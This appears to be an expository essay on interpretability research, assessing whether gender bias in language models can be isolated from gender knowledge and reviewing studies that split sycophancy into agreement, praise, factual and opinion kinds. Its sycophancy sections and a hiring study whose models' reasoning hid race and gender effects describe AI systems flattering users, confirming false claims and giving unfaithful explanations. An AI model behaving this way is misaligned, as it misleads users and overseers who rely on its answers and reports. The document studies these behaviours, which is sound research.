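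The random control is better than in many such studies, but the comparison still favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues searched a grid of 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds for the lowest bias on the same photos, but did not tune the random heads this way.

The CLIP study measured accuracy only on occupations, where gender is mostly a distraction. It didn't test the gender knowledge we want the model to keep, so it can't show whether gender bias and gender recognition are separable in CLIP. There is some reason to expect that removing the four heads would damage gender recognition, since the researchers selected them for responding to gender, and the texts that best describe the most important head include "A photo of a woman". It would take little work to test this by having CLIP match the same photos with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", with and without the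 four heads.

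## What a failure to separate two constructs shows

If every attempt to remove a model's gender stereotypes also damages its knowledge that sisters are female, a cautious conclusion is that nobody has yet found a safe way to remove the stereotypes. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on gender bias circuits draws the much stronger conclusion that "gender bias circuit" may not be a coherent idea.

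The case study examines the claim that gender bias is located in identifiable heads, directions or subspaces and that researchers can remove it surgically. It attributes this claim to Bolukbasi and colleagues, Vig and colleagues, and *Null It Out*, and grades it "weak" on all five of the project's kinds of validity. Its diagnosis is "construct incoherence", which Mechanistic Validity describes as a theoretical problem that more measurement can't fix.

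### The argument against a gender bias circuit

The reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model needs the same components for gender bias and for gender knowledge.
2. If bias had a separate mechanism, the methods that researchers used would have found it.
3. A claim about a behaviour's mechanism needs a mechanism specific to that behaviour.
4. So the claim that a circuit implements gender bias fails, however much evidence researchers add.

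Mechanistic Validity never states the premise about methods, but the argument needs it. Otherwise a separate mechanism could exist somewhere that nobody has looked.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true today. Whether the components are the same and whether the methods were good enough are both empirical questions. A single ablation that removed stereotypes but reliably preserved what the model knows about "sister" would overturn the conclusion. The premises do imply that more evidence of the usual kind, in which ablating a component lowers a bias score, won't help separate gender bias from gender knowledge.

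### Whether bias and knowledge need the same components

Whether gender bias and gender knowledge can be separated has so far depended on the model and the unit of analysis, so saying that they share "the same components" means little without naming the unit. Veloso and Schütze found that ablating neurons in Llama and Olmo weakened both, whereas Shan and Mueller reported that ablating features in Gemma lowered bias slightly and left name recognition intact. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, none of them about gender, and found that the tasks' circuits were nearly interchangeable when made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks but quite specific to each task when made of neurons.

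A circuit search also cannot show that a network needs the circuit it finds to produce a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The networks learned logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and there were often several incompatible interpretations of what a single circuit's neurons computed.

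Suppose, for example, that heads A and B can each carry gender from a noun to the end of the prompt. A search might return A for both "nurse" and "sister", which looks like complete overlap, or just as easily A for "nurse" and B for "sister", which looks like no overlap. All of these circuits would be faithful, and the model would be the same. Nobody knows how often large language models contain interchangeable components like these, since Méloux and colleagues enumerated circuits only in networks with a handful of neurons.

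Ablation is better evidence that a component is needed, but the case study doesn't report how ablating attention heads affects gender knowledge. Its table lists the effects of three interventions on bias, gender knowledge and general ability, and the gender knowledge entry for ablating attention heads is a question mark. The other two interventions act on directions and subspaces, so the table doesn't support the premise for the only intervention that acts on circuit components. The best support for the premise comes from GKnow, which the case study doesn't cite.

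### Whether the methods would have found a separate mechanism

How much we can learn from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a mechanism if one exists. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that bias has a separate mechanism. If a search would find such a mechanism 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%.

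Ten independent searches of the weaker kind would bring the chance down to about 3%. But ten searches that all ablate whole heads would miss the same cases, so together they may provide little more evidence than one. Researchers could estimate a method's success rate by training a model with a stereotype they know to be separable and checking how often the method separates it. Mechanistic Validity reports no such check.

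A success rate may be low because the unit is wrong. Li and Subramani ablated the neurons that most examples of the name task had in common, and accuracy on the task did not change. Yet the models could clearly do the task, and earlier researchers had found attention heads responsible for it in GPT-2 small. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers could still read information about a task from recordings of the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that individually responded to the task. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

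Finer units can also fail to separate the two constructs. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so a feature for stereotypes could be absent from the autoencoder a researcher uses.

Another reason is that interpretability papers seldom state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. For activation patching, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three:

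- The chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate routes that are normally dormant.
- The score reflects the property that the researchers care about.

In an audit of ten interpretability papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

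Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 papers, and again neither coder found a section dedicated to assumptions. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the main text, so they could have missed one. In the same audit, between 19 and 26 papers were found to substitute a score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

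Lin and Liu's most relevant warning for failed searches is that an ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the information over many components. The argument against a gender bias circuit also rests on the unstated assumption that researchers have tested every place where a cut could separate "nurse" from "sister".

The intervention may also be too weak. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing only one half would not have shown that each half could restore the other's activity.

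Backups of this kind could bias a search towards finding entanglement. Suppose a model has two routes that carry only stereotypes, and both lead into one attention head that also carries factual gender. Ablating either route alone has no effect, because the other compensates. Ablating the shared head disrupts the gender the model associates with both "nurse" and "sister". A researcher who ablates one component at a time will find only the shared head, even though ablating both routes together would separate the two constructs.

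*Philosophy of Science*, another page of the Mechanistic Validity catalogue, treats failed tests more carefully than the case study does. It follows the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. When an ablation has little effect, the claim about the circuit may be false, the method may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism. If several incompatible explanations fit the evidence, the page recommends the verdict "underdetermined", which would suit gender bias better than "incoherent".

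### Whether a behaviour needs a mechanism of its own

A car has no part for speeding. The same engine drives it at 30 and at 50 miles an hour, and whether 50 counts as speeding depends on the speed limit. Speeding is still real, the police can measure it, and it kills people. A mechanic who located speeding in the engine and removed the engine would stop the car from speeding, but would also stop it from driving at all.

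Under some definitions of gender bias, whether "she" after "nurse" is biased depends on a reference distribution or on the task, and the network need not represent either. The network could therefore produce biased and legitimate completions in exactly the same way, and people could still define the bias precisely, measure it and be harmed by it.

Philosophers call a category a functional kind if its members share what they do and not what they are made of. Clocks are an example, since some have pendulums and others have quartz crystals. GKnow hints that gender bias may be another. In the middle layers, the connections common to all the gender tasks mostly involve attention heads in Llama but mostly run between MLP blocks in Olmo. Both models still prefer stereotyped pronouns, so "gender bias" may describe the same behaviour in two differently wired models.

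The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to describe a system. The computational level is the problem it solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementational level is the parts that carry out the procedure. Mechanistic Validity requires that every verdict be given with its level. According to the case study, the evidence clearly supports the computational-level claim that models produce biased outputs. The problems are only with claims about where the bias is and how it works.

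Some theories of validity allow a construct to be meaningful without an internal mechanism. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the theories of Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Borsboom as ways to think about what language models can do. Borsboom's theory requires the attribute to exist and to cause the scores, which Freiesleben considers hard to defend for something like reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's theory, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations.

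A leading theory of human abilities predicts that people who are good at reasoning will also tend to have good working memory and process information quickly. Psychologists don't take this as a sign that reasoning is an incoherent construct. Likewise, a link between gender bias and gender knowledge is a problem for the construct of gender bias only if the theory behind it predicts that the two are unrelated.

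By this standard, the best evidence against the construct is that different bias benchmarks often give conflicting results for the same model, which the case study also mentions. This conflict would be a problem even if each benchmark's behaviour had a completely separate circuit, or if researchers never looked inside a network.

Some philosophers would resist separating functions from mechanisms so sharply. Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler tasks, is not distinct from mechanistic explanation. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends their argument against several objections but holds that the two kinds of explanation do differ if tasks are constituted independently of mechanisms. That condition seems to hold for gender bias, because we can decide that a model should treat female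 and male applicants alike without examining its attention heads.

The premise also wrongly implies that a mechanism for gender bias must serve only gender bias. If a head carries gender from "nurse" to the end of the prompt, it is part of how the model produces "she", whatever else it does. An account of that route could be correct and complete even if the model uses the same route for "sister". The route needs to be exclusive to bias only if someone wants to call it a "gender bias circuit" or delete it.

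Exclusive mechanisms might even be a bad sign. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing mechanisms may help models generalise, since a model that has learned to retrieve information in one context can apply the same operation in others. A model with a general route from nouns to pronouns can use "she" for "abbess" in sentence types where it has never seen the word. If it had separate routes for meaning and stereotype, it would have to learn the grammar of pronouns twice.

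### What the verdict covers

Defenders of the case study can reply that most of these objections don't apply to the claims it examines. Mechanistic Validity is a framework for claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M", and the case study examines claims that bias has a location from which researchers can cleanly remove it. Specificity is a fair requirement for those claims. The case study is also right that researchers often announce that they have debiased a model when they have only lowered its score on one benchmark.

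This is the best reading of the verdict, and it is largely correct, since nobody has shown that a particular set of heads is specific to gender bias. But some of the wording goes further. The case study infers from the shared components that the construct may not be well defined, and adds that if separable gender bias is incoherent, no instrument can validly measure it. In the index of case studies, Mechanistic Validity suggests that the question is "not well-posed".

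That inference conflicts with the project's own rules. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, researchers should define a construct before they choose their instruments, and independently of the components that a search returns. If the definition comes first, an overlap between components can show only that the network isn't organised as the definition might have led people to expect, not that the definition was bad.

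The project's specificity criterion is also milder than the way the case study applies it. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* asks researchers to test a circuit on an unrelated task and look for a score at least twice as high on its own task. A circuit that does equally well on both supports "a weaker and different claim", that it is a general-purpose structure. For gender, the weaker claim would be that researchers have found a gender circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* likewise recommends clarifying the construct after this kind of failure, which makes sense only if the construct can be repaired.

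### The evidence behind the grades

The newest study that the case study cites is from 2020, although Mechanistic Validity updated its general taxonomy in May 2026. The case study's evidence that debiasing fails comes from Gonen and Goldberg, who tested two sets of word embeddings and no transformers. They still found bias on measures that the debiasing methods hadn't targeted. For example, names like Amy were still associated with words about family, and names like Paul with words about careers. But they did not find a loss of gender knowledge. Both methods treated words like "mother" separately, and Gonen and Goldberg note that performance on word-similarity tests had not suffered.

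Other grades appear to be the project's own estimates. The case study describes a dose-response curve in which bias and knowledge always fall together as researchers remove more of the gender direction, but gives no data or citation for it. Its table of agreement between bias benchmarks uses words such as "low" and "moderate" instead of the correlations that a multitrait-multimethod matrix would contain.

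| Claim in the case study | Support it cites | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing often fails on new benchmarks | Gonen and Goldberg, on word embeddings | Supported in Llama: ablating 50 neurons lowered the stereotyped answer by 20.6 points on GKnow but by only 2.7 on StereoSet, which was not statistically significant |
| Removing the gender direction badly damages gender knowledge | None | Doubtful for word embeddings, where researchers exempted words like "sister" |
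| No strength of intervention reduces bias without reducing knowledge | None | Fits the ablations in Llama and Olmo; in doubt for names in Gemma |
| Bias benchmarks agree poorly | None | Supported by the studies that van der Wal reviewed |
| Different methods find bias in different places | Names four methods, with no figures for their overlap | Supported for GPT-2 small, where two teams found different heads |

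The ratio of benefit to damage varied with the number of neurons ablated. When Veloso and Schütze ablated 10 neurons in Llama, the expected answer lost 4.1 points on stereotypes and 1.4 on facts, a ratio of about 3 to 1. With 50 neurons, the ratio was 1.8 to 1. The smaller ablation was more selective by this measure, but it only made the model more likely to choose a neutral answer. Among the gendered answers for stereotyped nouns, the expected gender's share rose very slightly.

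The comparison of methods is also less damaging than it looks, because word embeddings have no attention heads, so a direction in an embedding and a head in GPT-2 cannot be the same component. A fair test of convergence has to use the same model and the same kind of unit, as the two studies of heads in GPT-2 small did.

The overall grades also warrant some caution, because the index rates an account of how a toy model does modular addition as "validated", while *The Five Validity Types* states that no published interpretability paper has reached that tier.

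### Four readings of a failed test

A failure to separate two constructs has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. Llama and Olmo may have no separate mechanism, but the results could also mean that neurons are the wrong unit, since Veloso and Schütze ablated nothing else. There is independent evidence that the measures are poor, and because benchmarks disagree, there is some reason to think that "gender bias" covers several things.

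| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| There is no separate mechanism | Interventions on heads, neurons, directions and connections, alone and in combination, all change both behaviours. The same methods do separate a stereotype that researchers deliberately trained into a model as a separable one. |
| Researchers used the wrong unit, or too weak an intervention | The behaviours come apart on new prompts when researchers switch to a finer unit, cut connections, or ablate backup components together. |
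| The measure is poor | The same intervention looks selective on one benchmark or scale and unselective on another, or the bias score also improves when researchers damage parts of the model unrelated to gender. |
| The construct is ill-defined | Reliable measures of "bias" disagree about the same unaltered model, and different interventions change different measures. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about which outputs count as biased. |

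## Splitting a construct: the case of sycophancy

When several attempts to isolate a behaviour fail, researchers can redescribe the behaviour instead of looking for a better method. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of redescription for decades, mostly in biology and neuroscience. Interpretability researchers have recently redescribed sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much.

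### How a mechanism can change the question

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe the search for a mechanism as a series of choices. Scientists start with a provisional description of a phenomenon, look for the part of the system responsible for it, and break it down into simpler functions. What they find may lead them to revise their initial description, which Bechtel and Richardson call reconstituting the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) concludes from this that the choice of what to explain is partly empirical, although it also reflects people's interests.

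Memory is the standard example. Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could learn new skills but couldn't retain new facts or events. Neuroscientists concluded that procedural memory (for skills) and declarative memory (for facts and events) are different kinds of memory because they have different mechanisms.

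The argument relies on the rule that one kind of thing can't have two independent mechanisms. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) shows that this rule is too simple. Disease can damage either kidney without damaging the other, but nobody thinks there are two kinds of blood filtering. Craver argues that we should split a kind only if the parts also differ in what triggers them, what they do or how they arose. The two kinds of memory pass this test because people acquire skills by practice and facts by hearing or reading them, and even sea slugs have simple forms of procedural memory.

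The opposite mistake is to lump different things together because they look alike from outside. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the questioner's head. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, use the horse to show why mechanisms matter, but they deny that mechanisms alone can settle whether two capacities are the same. No two mechanisms are physically identical, so whether they count as the same kind depends on how much detail we include, and which differences matter depends on what we want to explain. Scientists therefore use mechanisms to decide which capacities are the same, and capacities to decide which mechanisms are the same. Francken and colleagues don't think this circle is vicious, because scientists can revise the tasks, the capacities or the account of the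 mechanism each time round.

Neuroscientists have argued about how far brain data should change psychology's categories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the current debate largely to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who pointed out that the categories don't correspond neatly to brain activity. One region may be active in naming pictures, reading and many other tasks. Price and Friston proposed giving each region a label abstract enough to cover all of them, such as "sensorimotor integration". Activity in the region would then predict the function, and vice versa. But a label broad enough to fit every task may explain little about any one of them.

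In 2006 Russell Poldrack examined "reverse inference", in which researchers see activity in a brain region and infer that a person is using a particular mental process. The inference is weak if many other processes also activate the region. Poldrack and colleagues later began the Cognitive Atlas, a project to catalogue mental processes and the tasks that measure them. Francken and colleagues argue that brain data can't reform psychology's categories from the bottom up, because researchers need a task to interpret the data.

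Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit in a neural network as a hypothesis and recommend revisiting it after seeing the results. For example, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model, the individual features may differ between autoencoders while the subspace they occupy stays the same, so the subspace may be the better unit. Bechtel and Richardson argue that the behaviour to be explained is also a hypothesis.

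### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is true.

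Comparing sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement tests discriminant validity, since people want to keep genuine agreement. Comparing sycophantic agreement with sycophantic praise tests whether sycophancy is a single construct.

Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation on examples that don't show it from the average on examples that do. The examples came from nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, though the directions moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

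In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but sorted the two kinds of agreement correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. In late layers, they sorted the two kinds correctly 93% of the time.

They then steered three models with these directions. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged across layers. They call a layer selective if the target behaviour changes by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as either of the other two behaviours. For this comparison, they count any change below 1 point in the other behaviours as 1 point.

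| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
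| | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

These figures are weaker evidence about the two kinds of agreement than they appear. Before steering, the model agreed with practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. Suppose the model had only one general tendency to agree. Strengthening it would make the model accept false claims, with little effect on true ones, which it already accepted. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims, with little effect on false ones, which it already rejected. A single tendency would therefore produce small side effects too.

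A harder test avoids this problem. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and with a true one in 6.2%, so both rates could move either way. Steering changed them by the following number of points:

| Direction | Agreement with false claims: subtracted / added | Agreement with true claims: subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −4.5 / +2.9 | −0.2 / +0.1 |
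| Genuine agreement | −0.2 / +0.9 | −0.9 / +2.9 |
| Praise | +0.2 / +0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Each direction has the larger effect on its own behaviour, the crossover that a double dissociation requires. Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity ratios of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. Every side effect was below 1 point and was counted as 1, so each ratio equals the change in the target behaviour in points. These effects are small, and steering did little to repair the model, which still agreed with false claims in 45.3% of its answers.

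On a benchmark of longer conversations, the sycophantic direction made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. But the effect on the number of times the model changed its position was hardly selective, with an increase of 0.14 for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 for the genuine one.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, so praise and agreement came from separate outputs. They counted all praise as sycophantic, and introduced the user as a Caltech mathematics professor so that praise for simple arithmetic could never be deserved. The results support a split between praise and agreement, but they don't show whether steering could remove flattery without also removing deserved praise.

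### Sycophancy or only falsehood?

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the direction for sycophantic agreement might represent only that something false is present.

Vennemeyer and colleagues took two relevant precautions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and for which it assigned the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative. The model is therefore unlikely to have repeated a false claim because it lacked the right answer. They also included cases where the model disagreed with a claim. Correcting a false claim involves a falsehood in the prompt but no sycophancy, while a response that rejects a true claim is false without being agreement. A direction that represented only falsehood would not distinguish these cases from sycophantic agreement.

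However, a general signal for agreement and a general signal for a false answer could still produce the result together. Let each signal be 1 when present and 0 when absent:

| Case | Agreement | False answer | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

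The sum of the agreement and falsehood signals is highest for sycophantic agreement, and agreement minus falsehood is highest for genuine agreement. If the four cases are equally common, subtracting averages gives exactly these two directions. If the signals are at right angles and the falsehood signal is k times as strong as the agreement signal, the cosine between the two directions is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). This is close to 1 when k is close to 0, and 0.07 when k is 0.93. We would therefore expect the change from 0.99 to 0.07 if the model represents agreement in its early layers and falsehood only later.

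This account also predicts that steering will be selective. Adding both signals should push the model towards repeating a false claim. When the claim is true, the signals should roughly cancel, because the agreement signal favours repeating the claim and the falsehood signal favours a wrong answer.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out the direction for genuine agreement and could still detect and steer sycophantic agreement in later layers. The two-signal account also predicts this, because the sum and difference of the two signals are at right angles when the signals are equally strong. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. One test would be to add the sycophantic direction when the user has made no claim. If the model starts giving wrong answers anyway, the direction contains a general push towards falsehood. Another test would be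 to estimate a falsehood direction from plain statements, remove it, and see whether sycophantic agreement is still detectable.

The answer may not matter much for a repair, because separability depends only on which behaviours the steering changes. It matters more if the direction is used as a detector, because a detector of false answers would also flag ordinary lies.

### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophantic agreement itself into two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model starts neutral, then adopts the user's opinion.

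Baez and colleagues trained probes to recognise each kind of sycophancy and tested them on both kinds. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
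| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| | opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Gemma seems to have nearly one representation for both kinds, while Llama has two. In Gemma, either direction steered both kinds about equally well. In Llama, the rate of factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with its own direction and 11 with the other, while the rate of opinion sycophancy changed by 59 and 19. Each direction therefore affected its own kind more, but the separation was not clean because each also changed the other kind by at least 11 points.

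The split also improved the repair a little. With one combined direction, the lowest rates reached in Llama without spoiling too many replies were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two directions and separately chosen strengths, they were 9% and 7%, though these two rates may come from different settings. Two adjustable strengths also give more settings to try than one, so some improvement was likely even if the split was arbitrary. A fairer comparison would add a second direction from an arbitrary split of the same examples and test the chosen settings on new conversations.

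Baez and colleagues warn that the datasets may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, especially for factual sycophancy in Llama, where steering was weaker. They balanced the datasets on several features, including the topic and length of the conversations, and a human agreed with 88% of a sample of the automatic labels. Gemma and Llama also wrote their own replies to the same prompts, so differences in the replies may explain some of the contrast between the models. If the rest of the contrast is real, the split depends on how a particular model learned to give in, rather than on sycophancy in general.

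### When to stop splitting

Sycophancy could be split much further. Vennemeyer and colleagues mention emotional validation, acceptance of the user's framing, and mimicry as other possible parts. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose dividing sycophancy by apparent motive, based on a questionnaire model of human personality. The model agrees to preserve harmony in the passive affiliative mode, to win approval in the strategic ingratiation mode, and to avoid conflict in the defensive mode. They use these as labels and don't claim that the model has such motives.

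They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations with social pressure and used a different system prompt to induce each mode. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the mode with 100% accuracy. But only the system prompt changed between conditions, so the probes may just have detected which instructions the model had received. Probes might distinguish three prompts asking for different writing styles just as easily.

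Jain and colleagues partly addressed this by inducing the modes through the situation alone, and probes were still 96.7% accurate. After a correction for a constant difference between the two set-ups, probes trained on one were up to 81.7% accurate on the other. This is some evidence that the modes have something in common across prompts, but they acknowledge that the probes may be detecting regularities in the wording of the situations.

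The other results give less reason to split:

- A language model that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, with five to choose from. It recognised ingratiation in 72% of cases, mostly by its flattery, but the defensive mode in only 18.7%, which is no better than guessing.
- The modes share a dominant direction and differ mainly in weaker ones. Removing a mode's main directions caused less than 7% of the disruption that came from zeroing the whole layer.
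- Of 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for the affiliative mode than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. The abstract speaks of "distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads.
- Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy overall, and moral arguments produced the least in every mode.

This doesn't meet Craver's standard. The affiliative and defensive modes hardly differ in what they do, and the evidence that they have different triggers is mostly internal. Jain and colleagues also didn't try to steer the model from one mode to another, so nobody has shown that an intervention can change one mode without affecting the others. The case for separating ingratiation is stronger, but its main outward sign is flattery, which the split between agreement and praise already covers.

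A low cosine is not a good reason to split a construct either. In Llama-3.3-70B, the directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated from arithmetic and from general factual claims had a cosine of at most 0.68, lower than the 0.84 between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma. But few people would want "arithmetic sycophancy" as a separate construct, because a user who gets a false answer confirmed has the same problem whatever the subject.

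According to Francken and colleagues, missing a real difference makes a theory less useful for prediction and control, while separating things that behave alike adds detail that helps with neither. They would stop revising the categories when tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit together well enough for the purpose at hand, though they admit that a different set might fit better still.

Extra parts also make more work for researchers. Each part needs its own definition, prompts and measure, and researchers have to show that it differs from all the others. Going from two parts to six raises the number of pairs to test from one to 15. With that many comparisons, some pairs will look separable by chance, so a new split should have to pass on data that researchers didn't use to propose it, as Cronbach and Meehl asked of any revised construct.

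How many parts to split sycophancy into can also depend on whether the goal is to measure it or reduce it. A benchmark that compares models should score factual and opinion sycophancy separately, because a single average could hide that a fix worked on only one of them. One steering direction may be enough to reduce both in Gemma, but two are probably necessary in Llama.

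## Restating the question about gender bias

Researchers can also restate the question about gender bias. Asking where a network represents gender bias is useful only if the network represents bias separately from gender knowledge. Other questions don't require this separation. Several studies have tried to answer them, but most did not check what happens to words like "sister", whose meaning includes gender.

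### Does this task need gender at all?

A classifier doesn't need information about gender to decide whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor. In a task like this, we can remove both gender stereotypes and factual knowledge about gender, so it doesn't matter whether they share components.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained classifiers on top of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get a perfect training score from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

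Their repair, called SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

The search returned 46 features in Gemma, and the researchers judged all but three irrelevant. In the results below, a classifier whose answers were unrelated to gender would score 50% in the second column. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often.

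| Gemma-2-2B classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| 43 random features removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| 43 neurons removed | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

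Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the classifier no longer had access to most of the gender information. Removing neurons failed, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data. They explain that the neurons most involved in gender also help to identify the profession. But they removed only 43 neurons, which may be too few. In a separate experiment on grammar, reproducing half of Gemma's behaviour took about 50,000 neurons, compared with about 500 features and autoencoder error terms.

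Critics object that the task is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful, because the biographies are full of words like "she" and "his". They repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only ten features, all from just after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context. Accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 88.5% when Marks and colleagues removed 55 features from throughout the model. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining (93.1% and 89.0%). However, this classifier used an earlier layer of the model than SHIFT did, and deleting the words gave an accuracy of only 86.5% in SHIFT's layer. Still, the SHIFT experiment is stronger evidence that the task can be done without gender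 than that removing gender requires interpretability.

Deleting words is not enough to prevent bias if a model can infer gender or race from other details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models from 2024 and 2025 decide whom to interview, using CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, the gap in interview rates between groups was below 2 percentage points in the four open models. When the prompts also included a description of a real company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps reached 12 percentage points. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and the gaps were generally smaller for gender than for race. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. For example,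 Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations. For gender, they took the difference between the average activations for women and men, rescaled it, and used it as a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

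where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If women average 3 along this direction and men average 1, the edit moves every activation to 2. Setting everything to 0 instead worked in some models but made Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers, possibly because 0 is far from its normal values.

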